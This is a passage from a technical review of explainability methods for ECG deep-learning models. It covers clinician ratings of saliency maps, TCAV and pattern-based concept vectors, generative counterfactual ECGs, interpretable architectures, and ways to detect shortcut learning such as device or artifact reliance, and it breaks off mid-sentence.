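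Their network was less accurate, at 74% on the test set. Without knowing the patients' sex, two practicing physicians independently examined Grad-CAM maps for the normal ECGs that the network had classified with the most certainty. Neither found a part of the ECG that the maps consistently highlighted. The physicians had expected the maps to highlight the same part of the QRS complex in every beat, but this rarely happened. Their confidence in the network fell after they saw the maps.

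Storås and colleagues mostly blame the explanation method. This is plausible because the last convolutional layer had only five time steps, and the layer before it, which they used instead, also gave coarse maps. But the network may also have relied on noise or on different features in different patients, in which case the physicians were right to lose confidence. The researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities because they did not test the maps for faithfulness.

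The physicians noticed that about 93% of the maps for women were mostly dark blue, which indicates low importance, compared with 60% of the maps for men. They suggested that the network had learned typical male patterns and labelled an ECG as female when it found none. This would fit with Grad-CAM discarding negative results, which can leave a map almost empty when the decision is based on absent or opposing evidence.

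In *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification*, Riek, Gokhale and colleagues (2024) studied a more familiar task, detecting heart attacks caused by a blocked coronary artery, which need urgent treatment. Without seeing the maps, three clinicians first judged 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain and did about as well as their network (AUROC 0.855 and 0.872). They then rated the maps on a scale from −3 to +3.

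| Question | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Was the map helpful? | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Was the map clinically relevant? | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Are you confident in the prediction? | 1.71 | 0.56 |

The clinicians rated their confidence in the predictions higher than they rated the maps. The abstract mentions no group that saw the predictions alone, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the maps raised or lowered this confidence. The clinicians also noticed that the maps often emphasized leads I and aVL even when other leads had obvious ST changes. Riek and colleagues suspect that the layers that combine the 12 leads cause this. Redundancy among the limb leads is another possible explanation.

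Other surveys have been more favourable. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection for trustworthy cardiac arrhythmia in medical IoT*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports combining SHAP scores with text from a language model increased their trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The cardiologists rated statements about reports on representative beats and did not have to catch a wrong prediction. The result therefore shows that the reports were persuasive, which would be a problem if the explanations were wrong. Medical professionals surveyed in *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms* (2025) preferred saliency maps to altered versions of the ECG, but their preference likewise doesn't show which kind of explanation is more accurate.

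### How confirmation bias enters

People who judge a map by eye usually know the diagnosis and look for a reason why the highlighted part makes sense, and they can often find one. Arends and colleagues point out that a T-wave could be highlighted because of its height, its shape or the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T-wave. The map doesn't show which, so the viewer can choose whichever explanation fits.

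An attribution map can easily match clinical expectations by chance. Myocardial infarction, for example, can change the QRS complex, the ST segment and the T-wave, so a viewer could accept a highlight on any of them. In a beat with a PR interval of 160 ms, a QRS complex of 80 ms, an ST segment of 100 ms and a T-wave of 160 ms, the last three make up 340 of the 500 ms. A map whose highest point fell at random within those 500 ms would look right 68% of the time. If a researcher could choose among three independent random maps, at least one would look right 97% of the time.

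If viewers credit the network when a map looks sensible but blame the attribution method when it looks strange, no map can count as evidence against the network. Researchers can avoid this by writing down in advance which regions they expect the map to highlight and what they will conclude if it highlights others.

It also helps to have experts mark the ECG before they see any map, as in the CineECG study. A stricter test would mix real maps with decoys, such as maps from a network with random weights or maps of the same network's output for another diagnosis. If the experts approve of the decoys as often as the real maps, their approval is not evidence about the network. None of the clinician studies above describes such a control.

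The bias can affect patients once doctors use the maps in practice. In *From signal to bedside*, a letter responding to Arends and colleagues, Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026) warn that a convincing heatmap may anchor a doctor to the model's answer. They call for randomized studies in which some doctors see only the prediction and others also see an explanation. These studies should measure diagnostic accuracy, whether the doctors' confidence matches how often they are right, and how often they override the model's errors. Ratings of helpfulness cannot replace that last measurement, because a doctor misled into a wrong diagnosis by a heatmap may well rate it as helpful.

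## Asking what about the signal matters: concepts and altered ECGs

A heatmap can show which parts of an ECG mattered to a prediction, but not what about those parts mattered. It also scores each point separately, while many diagnoses depend on combinations of findings. Arends and colleagues give the example of a raised ST segment in V2 and V3, which can be normal on its own but suggests ischemia when it appears with Q-waves or with opposite changes in other leads. They propose six levels of explanation, ordered by how much each one conveys.

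| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explainability | Atrial fibrillation: 97% |
| 1 | Localization | A heatmap highlights the P-wave in V1 |
| 2 | Feature modulation | Shortening the PR interval makes the model more confident of sinus rhythm |
| 3 | Named features | ST elevation in V2 |
| 4 | Causal reasoning | ST elevation in the lower leads with opposite changes elsewhere suggests infarction |
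| 5 | Expert-level explanation | The ECG, the patient's history and the literature together make ischemia likely |

Attribution maps show only which parts of an ECG influenced the model's prediction. Arends and colleagues suggest that counterfactual ECGs, which are recordings altered to change the prediction, could also show how features must change to alter it and identify those features by name. Concept tests also use named features, starting from a property that cardiologists have already defined, such as a QRS complex of at least 120 ms.

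The levels rank explanations by how informative they are, not by how faithful they are to the network. A program could reach level 3 without examining the network, by attaching the words "ST elevation in V2" to every predicted infarction.

### Testing a concept with TCAV

The best-known concept test is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. For an ECG network, the steps are:

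1. Collect ECGs that have the property, and a random set of ECGs that don't.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one inner layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from these activations. Its weights form the concept activation vector (CAV), *v*.
4. For each patient with the diagnosis of interest, calculate how the network's output would change if the activations moved slightly along *v*.
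5. Count the share of these patients whose output would rise.

If a(x) is the layer's activations for recording x, and h is the part of the network that turns them into the output for the diagnosis, the last two steps are:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

TCAV score = (number of patients in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of patients in the class)

S(x) is a directional derivative, the gradient's component along the vector. It measures how the output responds to a change in a whole pattern of activations, rather than in one voltage as saliency does.

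Suppose a layer has two neurons and the vector for a wide QRS complex is (0.8, 0.6). Five patients have left bundle branch block:

| Patient | Gradient for the two neurons | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.2 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.8 |
| C | (1, −1) | 0.2 |
| D | (0.1, 0) | 0.08 |
| E | (0.5, −1) | −0.2 |

Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Patient D counts as much as patient A, even though the effect in A is more than 25 times as large. A high score therefore shows that the effect has a consistent direction, but not how large it is.

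A single high score is also weak evidence. If the gradients for all patients in a class point in roughly the same direction, almost any vector, even a random one, gives a score near 0 or near 1. This problem becomes visible only when the test is repeated with different random vectors, because some score near 0 and others near 1.

### Five concepts in two architectures

Wagner and colleagues applied TCAV to the two designs they had used for their attribution maps, a small convolutional network and a larger residual one. For each disease, they compared several textbook rules and chose the one that best matched the labels in PTB-XL. They also included age and sex to see whether the networks exploited them despite receiving only the ECG.

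They trained ten networks per architecture and ten vectors per network, with new random negative examples each time. This gave 100 TCAV scores for every combination of architecture, layer, concept and diagnosis. They accepted a result only if it met three conditions:

- The linear classifier separated the examples with more than 70% accuracy.
- The middle half of the 100 scores spanned less than 0.25.
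- That middle half did not include 0.5.

The second condition deals with the random vectors described above. If half the scores were 0 and half were 1, the middle half would span the whole range from 0 to 1 and the result would fail.

| Concept | Definition | Main accepted effects on the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Wide QRS complex | At least 120 ms | Raises left bundle branch block, lowers normal |
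| Sokolow-Lyon index | R-wave in V5 plus S-wave in V1 above 3.5 mV | Raises hypertrophy |
| Pathological Q-waves | Any of three criteria for earlier infarction | Raises anterior and inferior infarction, lowers normal |
| Age | Over 75 | Small network, one layer: lowers normal, raises hypertrophy and both infarctions. Residual network, two layers: raises all the diseases |
| Sex | Female | Both networks: raises normal. Small network: also raises anterior infarction, lowers inferior infarction and hypertrophy. Residual network: also raises left bundle branch block |

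The effects of the three disease concepts on the corresponding diagnoses held in nearly all the layers shown, in both architectures. The Sokolow-Lyon index had no consistent negative effect on the normal output, which makes sense because many healthy people exceed the limit. But it lowered the output for infarction, where R-waves tend to shrink.

The result for QRS width adds the most useful information to the heatmaps, which could show that the QRS complex mattered but not whether its width did. Wagner and colleagues conclude that the networks use the experts' rules and that the concept results agree with their combined attribution maps.

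The agreement is less clear for hypertrophy. The combined maps showed little importance for the S-wave, one of the two amplitudes added in the Sokolow-Lyon index. But patients with a high index usually also have a tall R-wave in V5, so the concept vector may mostly represent the R-wave. TCAV would then give a high score even to a network that ignores the S-wave. A better test of the S-wave would use two groups of patients with equally tall R-waves in V5 but different S-waves in V1.

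The age result has a similar problem. People over 75 have more heart disease than a random sample of patients, so a classifier can identify many of them from signs of disease. Moving along the resulting vector would raise the disease outputs even in a network that had learned nothing about age. The result therefore shows only that something associated with age matters, although Wagner and colleagues take it as evidence that the networks exploit age "to a certain degree". The result for female sex has the same weakness, since normal ECGs are more common among the women in PTB-XL. Using comparison groups of younger patients, or of men, with the same diagnoses would remove much of the difference in disease.

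None of the three conditions would detect such errors, because the same imbalance between the groups is present in all 100 repetitions. The scores can therefore be consistent and still describe the wrong property.

### Readable from a layer but not used

A linear classifier can find a property in a layer even if the later layers ignore it. The directional derivative should then be close to zero, but in practice it may not be, because the classifier's vector may point in a direction that the network does use.

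Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, trace one cause of misleading TCAV scores to distractors, meaning variation in the activations unrelated to the concept. A classifier is trained to separate the examples as well as possible, and cancelling out a distractor helps. Suppose neuron 1 responds to both a wide QRS complex and muscle noise, while neuron 2 responds only to muscle noise. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 isolates QRS width, so the classifier learns the vector (1, −1). If the network's output depends only on the noise and equals minus neuron 2, its gradient is (0, −1), and S(x), the dot product of the gradient and the vector, is 1 for every ECG. The TCAV score is therefore 1, the maximum, even though the network doesn't use QRS width.

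Their alternative, the pattern-based CAV, models how the activations change with the concept instead of how to recognise the concept from the activations. With yes-or-no labels it is simply a difference of averages:

v_pattern = mean activations with the concept − mean activations without it

In the example, the noise averages out and the vector is (1, 0), so S(x) is 0, as it should be.

In image experiments with artificial concepts, Pahde and colleagues knew the true direction because they could compare each picture with and without the concept. The pattern-based vectors were closer to this direction in every convolutional layer they tested, although the classifiers' vectors separated the examples better. They also generated pictures of birds in which a single part, such as the wing, defined each class and the other parts varied at random. A network has to use the defining part to classify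 these birds, so the TCAV score for that part should be as far as possible from 0.5. It was in all three networks with the pattern-based vectors, but in only one with the classifiers' vectors.

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, repeat the warning about linear classifiers and use concept vectors to find data artifacts, including in ECGs. But the pattern-based vector also has a weakness, because it includes everything that differs on average between the two groups. Suppose neuron 1 now measures only QRS width, and neuron 2 measures T-wave abnormality, which is 0.8 higher on average in patients with a wide QRS complex. The network's output equals neuron 2.

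| Situation (the network ignores QRS width in both) | S(x) with the classifier's vector | S(x) with the pattern-based vector |
|---|---|---|
| Both neurons respond to the same noise | 1 | 0 |
| Abnormal T-waves accompany wide QRS complexes | 0 | 0.8 |

The classifier does not need neuron 2 in the second situation because neuron 1 already separates the groups. Pahde and colleagues leave the problem of correlated concepts to future research, but it is serious for ECGs because a single disease often changes several waves at once. An auditor can compute both vectors from the same examples with little extra computation and treat a disagreement between them as a warning. Reporting the size of S(x) also helps, because the TCAV score depends only on signs, and a value that should be zero will have a random sign in practice.

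Even if both vectors agree, the evidence comes from groups of patients who differ in more than one way. Changing only that property in a single ECG is a more direct test.

### Generating an altered ECG

Some changes are easy to make by hand, such as raising an ST segment. Others, such as turning a normal rhythm into atrial fibrillation, are not. Jang, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling AI-ECG using Generative Counterfactual XAI Framework*, use StyleGAN2, a network originally designed to generate images, to create the altered recordings. Their method is called GCX. For a recording x and a model f, it generates a positive counterfactual x⁺ and a negative counterfactual x⁻:

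f(x⁺) > f(x) > f(x⁻)

A generator of this kind turns a list of numbers into an artificial ECG. Because it has learned from real recordings, changing the numbers usually gives another ECG that looks realistic. Without the generator, a search for ECG changes that raise the model's output could end with tiny, meaningless disturbances.

The researchers first tested GCX on six networks that measure a known feature in lead II: the height of the P-wave, R-peak or T-wave, the PR interval, the time between beats, or the variability of that time. In each case, the measured feature increased in the positive counterfactuals and decreased in the negative ones. They then explained two networks with medical targets:

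| Target | Direction | Changes in the generated ECGs |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium in the blood | Higher | Taller T-wave, longer PR interval, wider QRS complex |
| Potassium in the blood | Lower | Flatter T-wave, taller P-wave, lower ST segment, prominent U-wave (a small wave after the T-wave) |
| Atrial fibrillation | More likely | P-waves disappear, beats become irregular |

These changes match textbook descriptions and are more specific than the saliency maps computed for comparison. For potassium, saliency highlighted the T-wave but didn't show whether it should be taller or flatter. For atrial fibrillation, it highlighted the P-wave but not the irregular rhythm. A series of counterfactuals can also show how the ECG changes gradually, for example as the predicted potassium level rises from 2 to 7 mmol/L.

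### Did the model or the generator make the change?

The textbook match is weaker evidence than it seems. High potassium often makes the T-wave taller and the QRS complex wider together, so a generator trained on ECGs from such patients may have learned to change both at once. If the network used only the T-wave, the generator could still widen the QRS complex in every counterfactual, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the network uses QRS width.

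*Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an abstract on the same eight models, reports that all feature differences between original and counterfactual ECGs were significant (p < 0.01). These tests do not rule out changes introduced by the generator itself, because a change it adds every time would also be significant.

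The six measuring networks would make a good control. If the counterfactuals for the network that measures T-wave height also had wider QRS complexes and longer PR intervals, those changes would probably come from the generator. The published results focus mainly on the feature each network was trained to measure, but this comparison could be made with the existing models.

Researchers can also test each change separately. Suppose the network estimates a potassium level of 4.5 mmol/L for the original ECG and 6.5 for the counterfactual. They copy only the new T-wave into the original, then only the new QRS complex:

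| ECG | Estimated potassium (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Original | 4.5 |
| Original with the new T-wave | 6.4 |
| Original with the new QRS complex | 4.5 |
| Full counterfactual | 6.5 |

Here the T-wave accounts for nearly all the change, and the wider QRS complex has no effect on its own. The joins between the copied and original parts have to be smooth, or the test has the same problems as a deletion test with a bad filler.

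The generator can also leave out something that the network does use. Jang and colleagues did not see the slow heart rates and conduction disturbances that high potassium can cause. The network may ignore them, or the generator may have had too few examples to produce them. For the same reason, a generator that produces only clean signals could hide a network's dependence on noise. The researchers warn that GCX can produce unrealistic ECGs and is most useful for well-trained models on well-established datasets. This limits its value for auditors, who cannot assume that the model is sound.

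A good counterfactual should alter the prediction with the smallest possible change to the input and still be plausible, but these aims can conflict. *MiMICRI*, a framework for explaining models of heart MRI scans, uses both criteria. *Counterfactual Explanations for Myocardial Infarction Classification from ECG Signals* uses similar criteria and adds a preference for changes concentrated in a few places. Raising only the T-wave is a smaller change than also widening the QRS complex, but changing both may be more plausible for a patient with high potassium. An auditor should usually prefer the smaller change, because each additional one makes it harder to tell what the network used.

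Counterfactuals are hardest to check where no textbook pattern exists. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* applied GCX to a network that screens for a weakly pumping left ventricle in patients with left bundle branch block. As the predicted probability rose, the R-waves grew and the S-waves became shallower or narrower. The study concludes that the model depends most on these two changes, but it shows them in only one representative patient. Copying the new R-waves and S-waves into other patients' recordings would test this conclusion directly.

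### Three kinds of explanation in one toolkit

ExECG, the toolkit by Jang and Jo, combines attribution maps, TCAV and counterfactuals. Its Wrapper gives uniform access to a model's inputs, outputs and inner layers. The Explainer runs the chosen method, and the Visualizer draws the results on a standard ECG chart. The toolkit also includes an ECG generator and a set of labelled examples for concepts, which general explanation packages lack.

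Jang and Jo demonstrate all three methods on a network that detects atrial fibrillation. For one ECG, the counterfactual raised the predicted probability from 0.0005 to 0.7712. It had weaker P-waves and irregular beats, as expected, but the height of the trace also varied in ways that they could not attribute to the disease. Those variations might have come from the generator or influenced the network, and the overlaid traces cannot show which.

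In the TCAV analysis, the concept "atrial fibrillation" scored well above 0.5 in every layer tested, while "abnormal T-wave" and "bradycardia" stayed close to 0.5. The high score is expected because the concept examples have the same diagnosis that the network was trained to detect, so the concept vector points towards ECGs that the network already recognises. The result confirms that the network detects atrial fibrillation but does not show how. Separate concepts for missing P-waves and irregular beats would be more informative if the examples included patients with only one of the two signs.

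A shared toolkit makes it easier to run all three methods on the same model with the same settings and to repeat the analysis later, but it cannot make their results independent. If a generator and a concept set are both based on ECGs from patients with typical atrial fibrillation, their results can be biased in the same direction.

### Models built to be interpretable

Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 article that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models rather than explanations of black boxes. A separate explanation only approximates the model, so it will be wrong in some cases, and the user may not know which. If an interpretable model is about as accurate, there is little reason to accept that risk.

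Thambawita, Isaksen and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-IMN*, try to combine the two approaches. For each ECG, a deep network generates a set of weights W and a constant b, and a linear formula then makes the prediction:

z = Σ_i W_i(x) × x_i + b(x)

The product W_i × x_i is the exact contribution of point *i* to this sum, so no separate attribution method is needed. On PTB-XL, the model distinguished infarction from normal ECGs with an AUROC of 0.963, compared with 0.979 for an ordinary convolutional network at the same sampling rate. For conduction disturbances, the best version reached 0.970, compared with 0.973.

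Thambawita and colleagues describe the resulting explanations as faithful by design, which is true of the last step, but the weights come from a deep network that is as opaque as any other. The patient in the earlier two-input example has an R-peak of 1.5 mV and an ST segment of 0.1 mV. If the correct score is 2 × ST, or 0.2, the deep network could read the ST segment, then give the R-peak a weight of 0.2/1.5 = 0.133 and the ST segment a weight of zero. The formula would produce the right score, and the network could adjust the weight in the same way for every other patient. The map would then assign all the importance to the R-peak, even though it has no influence on the prediction.

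Training may even encourage such maps, because it applies a small penalty to large weights to keep the explanation sparse. In the example, contributing 0.2 through the R-peak takes a weight of 0.133, but through the ST segment it takes a weight of 2. The penalty therefore favours tall waves, which builds an amplitude bias into the model. This effect may be too weak to matter much, but the map still needs testing. If a tester alters the ST segment, the deep network has to generate new weights for the altered ECG, because keeping the old ones would only repeat the arithmetic of the map.

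The displayed map can also be coarse. Thambawita and colleagues suggest summing contributions over windows of about half a second to remove noise, but one window can contain a whole QRS complex, ST segment and T-wave.

Other designs make different parts of the model readable. In *A Novel Variational Autoencoder Framework for Explainable AI‐ECG*, Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues trained a network on more than three million ECGs to describe each recording by its position along a set of continuous axes. Predictions from such axes are easier to follow if moving along each axis changes one recognisable feature, and this has to be checked for every axis. Arends and colleagues also mention prototype models, which explain a prediction by showing similar ECGs that the model has learned, though the reader still has to work out which similarity mattered.

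A developer who has not yet chosen a model can compare these designs with a conventional network and decide whether any loss of accuracy is acceptable. An auditor, however, usually has to examine the model that the developer submits. An interpretable model trained on the same data could not replace it in the audit, because the two models might use different parts of the ECG.

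## Searching for shortcuts and stating the result of an audit

An auditor of a finished model has to find out whether its accuracy depends on conditions that other hospitals do not share. Training optimises a network only for correct labels, so the network may learn a shortcut, such as recognising the recording device. Explanations can help confirm a suspected shortcut but are much less reliable for finding one that nobody suspects.

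### How ECG models can learn shortcuts

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes misleading correlations that exist in the world from those that arise from how researchers collect data. In ECGs, pacemakers could be an example of the first, because they are more common in people with heart disease. A hospital that contributes most of the ill patients to a dataset would be an example of the second. According to the survey, networks often learn a shortcut instead of the relevant features because it is simpler or less noisy. For instance, a device's filter alters every recording in much the same way, while signs of disease vary between patients.

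ECGs contain plenty of information about their origin. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) combined 103,438 recordings from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. A classifier identified the source with 96.9% accuracy from the ECG, age and sex, compared with 62.5% when using only the diagnoses. Always naming the largest source would be right 42% of the time. Preprocessing may have made the task easier. The diagnostic networks received recordings padded with zeros to about 16 seconds, and the original lengths differed between sources. If the source classifier received the same input, it could have used the amount of padding to identify the source.

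The George B. Moody PhysioNet Challenge 2025 shows how such information can become useful for a diagnosis. Teams had to detect Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart. Reyna, Koscova and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG*, describe the training data:

| Source | Recordings | With Chagas disease | Samples per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-15% (Brazil) | 335,621 | 1.9% | 400 |
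| SaMi-Trop (Brazil) | 1,631 | 100% | 400 |
| PTB-XL (Germany) | 21,779 | 0% | 500 |

A network that recognised which recordings came from SaMi-Trop would find about a fifth of the positive training recordings without learning any sign of the disease. Teams were scored on the share of all infected patients whose recordings their model ranked in the top 5%, so a random ranking scores 0.05. The median score was 0.279 on the validation data but 0.100 on one of the hidden test sets. This drop could be due to a source shortcut or to differences between the patients. Everyone in SaMi-Trop already had heart damage from the disease, which many infected people do not have.

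A network may also ignore information that it contains. Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysioTRACE*, therefore test whether a diagnosis depends on the recording device, not just whether the device is identifiable. They start with a foundation model, a large pre-trained network that turns each ECG into a list of numbers, and fit two simple classifiers to these numbers. The exposed classifier learns from data in which device and diagnosis go together. For the control classifier, they weight the same data so that device and diagnosis are independent. They then test both classifiers on the same unseen recordings, weighted first to preserve the original association and then to reverse it:

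D = AUROC with the original association − AUROC with the reversed association

excess vulnerability = D(exposed) − D(control)

For example, if the exposed classifier's score falls from 0.85 to 0.75 and the control's from 0.82 to 0.80, the excess vulnerability is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. Both tests use the same recordings, so harder patients in one of them cannot explain this difference.

In PTB-XL, a classifier on the ECGFounder model relied on the recording device, and removing a single direction from the model's activations eliminated 91% of the excess vulnerability. There was no sign of reliance for a pair of devices that had almost no association with the diagnosis. A classifier on another model, CLEF-Small, also relied on the device, but the corresponding direction contained diagnostic information too, and removing it would have lowered AUROC by 0.039. These results are good evidence that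 ECG classifiers can use device-related information, but they do not isolate the effect of the device itself, because devices in PTB-XL also differ in the period, workflow and patients they represent.

Two other plausible ECG shortcuts serve here as hypothetical examples. A network that screens for a weak heart could recognise the narrow spikes of a pacemaker, and would then mainly find patients whom doctors have already treated. Electrical noise from one ward's equipment could reveal that a patient was in intensive care. An auditor can test for both shortcuts but should not present them as known faults of ECG models.

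### Reveal2Revise on a planted ECG artifact

Pahde and colleagues made an ECG network learn a shortcut and then tried to remove it. They used PTB-XL recordings with 23 diagnostic labels and a residual network, XResNet1d50. In half the recordings with left ventricular hypertrophy, they replaced the first second of lead II with a constant high value. Among patients without hypertrophy, the trained network wrongly predicted the condition in 43% when their recordings contained this artifact, compared with almost none when the recordings did not.

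Overall accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%. If accuracy is an average over the 23 labels, a drop of about this size is expected, because a 43% error rate on one label raises the average error rate by less than two percentage points. An auditor who checked only overall accuracy could easily dismiss the fault.

Their framework, Reveal2Revise, has four steps:

1. **Reveal.** The researchers computed LRP scores for neurons in the last convolutional layer and grouped recordings with similar scores. The altered recordings formed a coherent group but did not stand out as unusual, presumably because half the class contained the artifact. Grouping the neurons instead exposed a few that responded to the artifact. Another method, which looks for typical prediction strategies within a class, found one that used the artifact and covered 50% of the hypertrophy recordings.
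2. **Model the bias.** A concept activation vector represents the artifact inside the network. The dot product of this vector and a recording's activations gives a bias score. A person inspects the highest-scoring recordings, corrects the labels for the artifact, and computes the vector again. Applying LRP to the bias score instead of the diagnosis shows where the artifact lies.
3. **Revise.** One option is to continue training with a penalty on sensitivity to the artifact, either in the marked part of the signal (RRR) or along the concept vector (RR-ClArC). Another, P-ClArC, needs no training and adjusts the activations along the vector whenever the network runs.
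4. **Re-evaluate.** The researchers tested each revised network on clean recordings and on copies with the artifact added to every class.

For the second step, the study measures how accurately artifacts can be found and located, but only in images. In chest X-rays, vectors from late layers identified pacemakers well (AUROC up to 0.98), but a vector from an early layer did much worse (0.70). For the ECGs, the researchers already knew which second they had altered.

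| Network | False positives for hypertrophy, artifact present | Share of relevance in the first second | Distance of TCAV score from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43% | 48% | 0.06 |
| RRR | 32% | 57% | 0.06 |
| RR-ClArC | 9% | 26% | 0.09 |
| P-ClArC | 2% | 28% | 0.10 |

Accuracy on clean recordings stayed at 96% in every case, and P-ClArC almost eliminated the false positives. But the explanations did not reliably reflect this improvement. RRR reduced the false positives even though the share of relevance on the artifact rose. The TCAV score was close to 0.5, the value for no influence, in the original network, which clearly used the artifact, and further from 0.5 in the two networks with the best corrections. An auditor who relied on TCAV would have cleared the faulty network and preferred it to the repaired ones. The false positives are better evidence because they measure what the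 network does when the artifact appears.

The published results also do not include how many patients with hypertrophy the corrected networks still found. A network that never predicted hypertrophy would have no false positives for it, and its average accuracy over 23 labels would barely change because only about one recording in ten has this diagnosis. Any re-evaluation should therefore report sensitivity for the affected diagnosis.

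### When the auditor does not know what to look for

Planting an artifact gives researchers an advantage that auditors rarely have, because they know what the explanation should reveal. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens without this knowledge. They trained image networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and gave one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the artifact to images that the network had assigned to other classes:

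spurious score = share of these images that switch to the artifact's class

The researchers classed networks scoring above 0.85 as faulty and those scoring below 0.1 as normal. They then compared attribution maps using a similarity score, where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays with a visible tag, the faulty network's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against a map of the tag alone. A normal network's maps of the same images still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag was not proof of a shortcut. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur.

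On images without a tag, maps from faulty and normal networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, which is weak on the researchers' scale. The maps did differ, but this would not help an auditor who has only one network, and two normal networks trained from different starting weights might differ just as much.

In the same study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, said whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The table gives their median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

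| Participants saw | Normal, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Normal, warned of possible shortcuts | Faulty, warned of possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Attribution maps and TCAV scores made people who had not been warned more cautious about the faulty network, but not cautious enough to reject it. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that users can confirm a visible shortcut with explanations if they already suspect it.

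Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human viewer with a classifier in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* and reached a partly different conclusion. For each artifact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks to recognise simple shapes. They then trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The EDS is the classifier's accuracy on this test, where 0.5 is chance. For integrated gradients, it was between 0.72 and 0.83 on one set of images and at least 0.98 on another. On the second set, it stayed above 0.98 even for images that lacked the artifact and came from unaffected classes, where a person would see nothing suspicious.

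The two studies are compatible because the maps contained information about the shortcut that people could not read. The classifier also had an advantage over an auditor, since it had learned from 70 networks with exactly the same artifact. To use this approach on an ECG model, an auditor would have to train many similar networks with and without each suspected shortcut.

Both studies date from 2022 and used images, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to time series. The later ECG experiment by Pahde and colleagues is somewhat encouraging, because grouping explanations from many recordings does not require the auditor to suspect a particular shortcut beforehand. But the researchers knew which groups to look for, and the artifact, a flat line lasting a full second, is unusually conspicuous. The experiment does not show how often an auditor who was unaware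 of the artifact would notice it.

### Shortcuts spread over the whole recording

Mains hum, the 50 or 60 Hz interference from the power supply, is present throughout a recording. If a network detected only 50 Hz hum, its saliency map would show fine stripes of equal strength throughout, which a reader would probably take for noise. Gradient times input would be more misleading because it multiplies these stripes by the voltage. The tall QRS complexes would then dominate the map, and the network would appear to rely on the heartbeat.

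Averaging aligned beats does not help much, because the hum is not synchronised with the heart and signed scores tend to cancel out. Filtering is even harder to recognise. A filter that removes high frequencies rounds off the steep slopes of the QRS complex, so a network that identifies the filter may rely on the QRS complex, which a cardiologist expects to be important anyway.

Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, offer a way to attribute the prediction to frequencies. Any recording is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the discrete Fourier transform (DFT) calculates the size r_k and the phase φ_k of each one. Their method, DFT-LRP, adds a step in front of the trained network that reassembles the recording from these waves. The network's output stays the same, but LRP can now continue back to the frequencies:

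R_k = r_k × Σ_n cos(2πkn/N − φ_k) × R_n/x_n

Here x_n is the voltage at time point *n*, R_n is its ordinary LRP score, and N is the number of points. The formula omits a constant factor that depends on N. The frequency scores add up to the same total as the time scores.

The researchers tested the method on recordings of spoken digits, adding pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, only to the zeros. The trained network classified 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever digit was spoken. The only visible warning on the time map was some importance in the silence before and after the word. On the frequency map, importance was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

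Vielhaben and colleagues also examined a network that sorts single heartbeats into five types with 95.3% accuracy. In 44.3% of the test beats, the highest score fell on frequency zero, which represents the average voltage of the recording. They conclude that the network relied on a shortcut. This is possible, but the formula multiplies by the amplitude r_k, which biases the scores toward large components. If preprocessing left most voltages above zero, the average would be the largest component and would tend to score highly. The beats were also padded to a fixed length. If the padding was zeros, the average would depend partly on beat length, which is medically relevant for premature beats. Adding a small constant to each recording and measuring the change in output would show how sensitive the network is to the average.

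Frequency maps are therefore a useful addition to time maps for detecting hum and filtering, but they blur signs that occur at one moment. A short QRS complex contains many frequencies, so its importance spreads across the frequency map, just as the importance of hum spreads across the time map. Computing the frequencies in short windows is a compromise, since a window of 0.2 seconds can only separate frequencies that are at least about 5 Hz apart. Vielhaben and colleagues also note that treating each lead separately cannot reveal interactions between leads.

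An auditor who already suspects a particular frequency can test it without a frequency map. For example, adding 50 Hz hum to clean recordings and filtering it out of noisy ones shows directly whether the model's diagnosis depends on it. The map is most useful for deciding which frequencies to test.

### Measuring an auditor's detection rate

A report that an auditor found no shortcut means little unless readers know how often the auditor finds one that exists. A planted-shortcut test can measure this, using the design of Adebayo and colleagues with ECGs:

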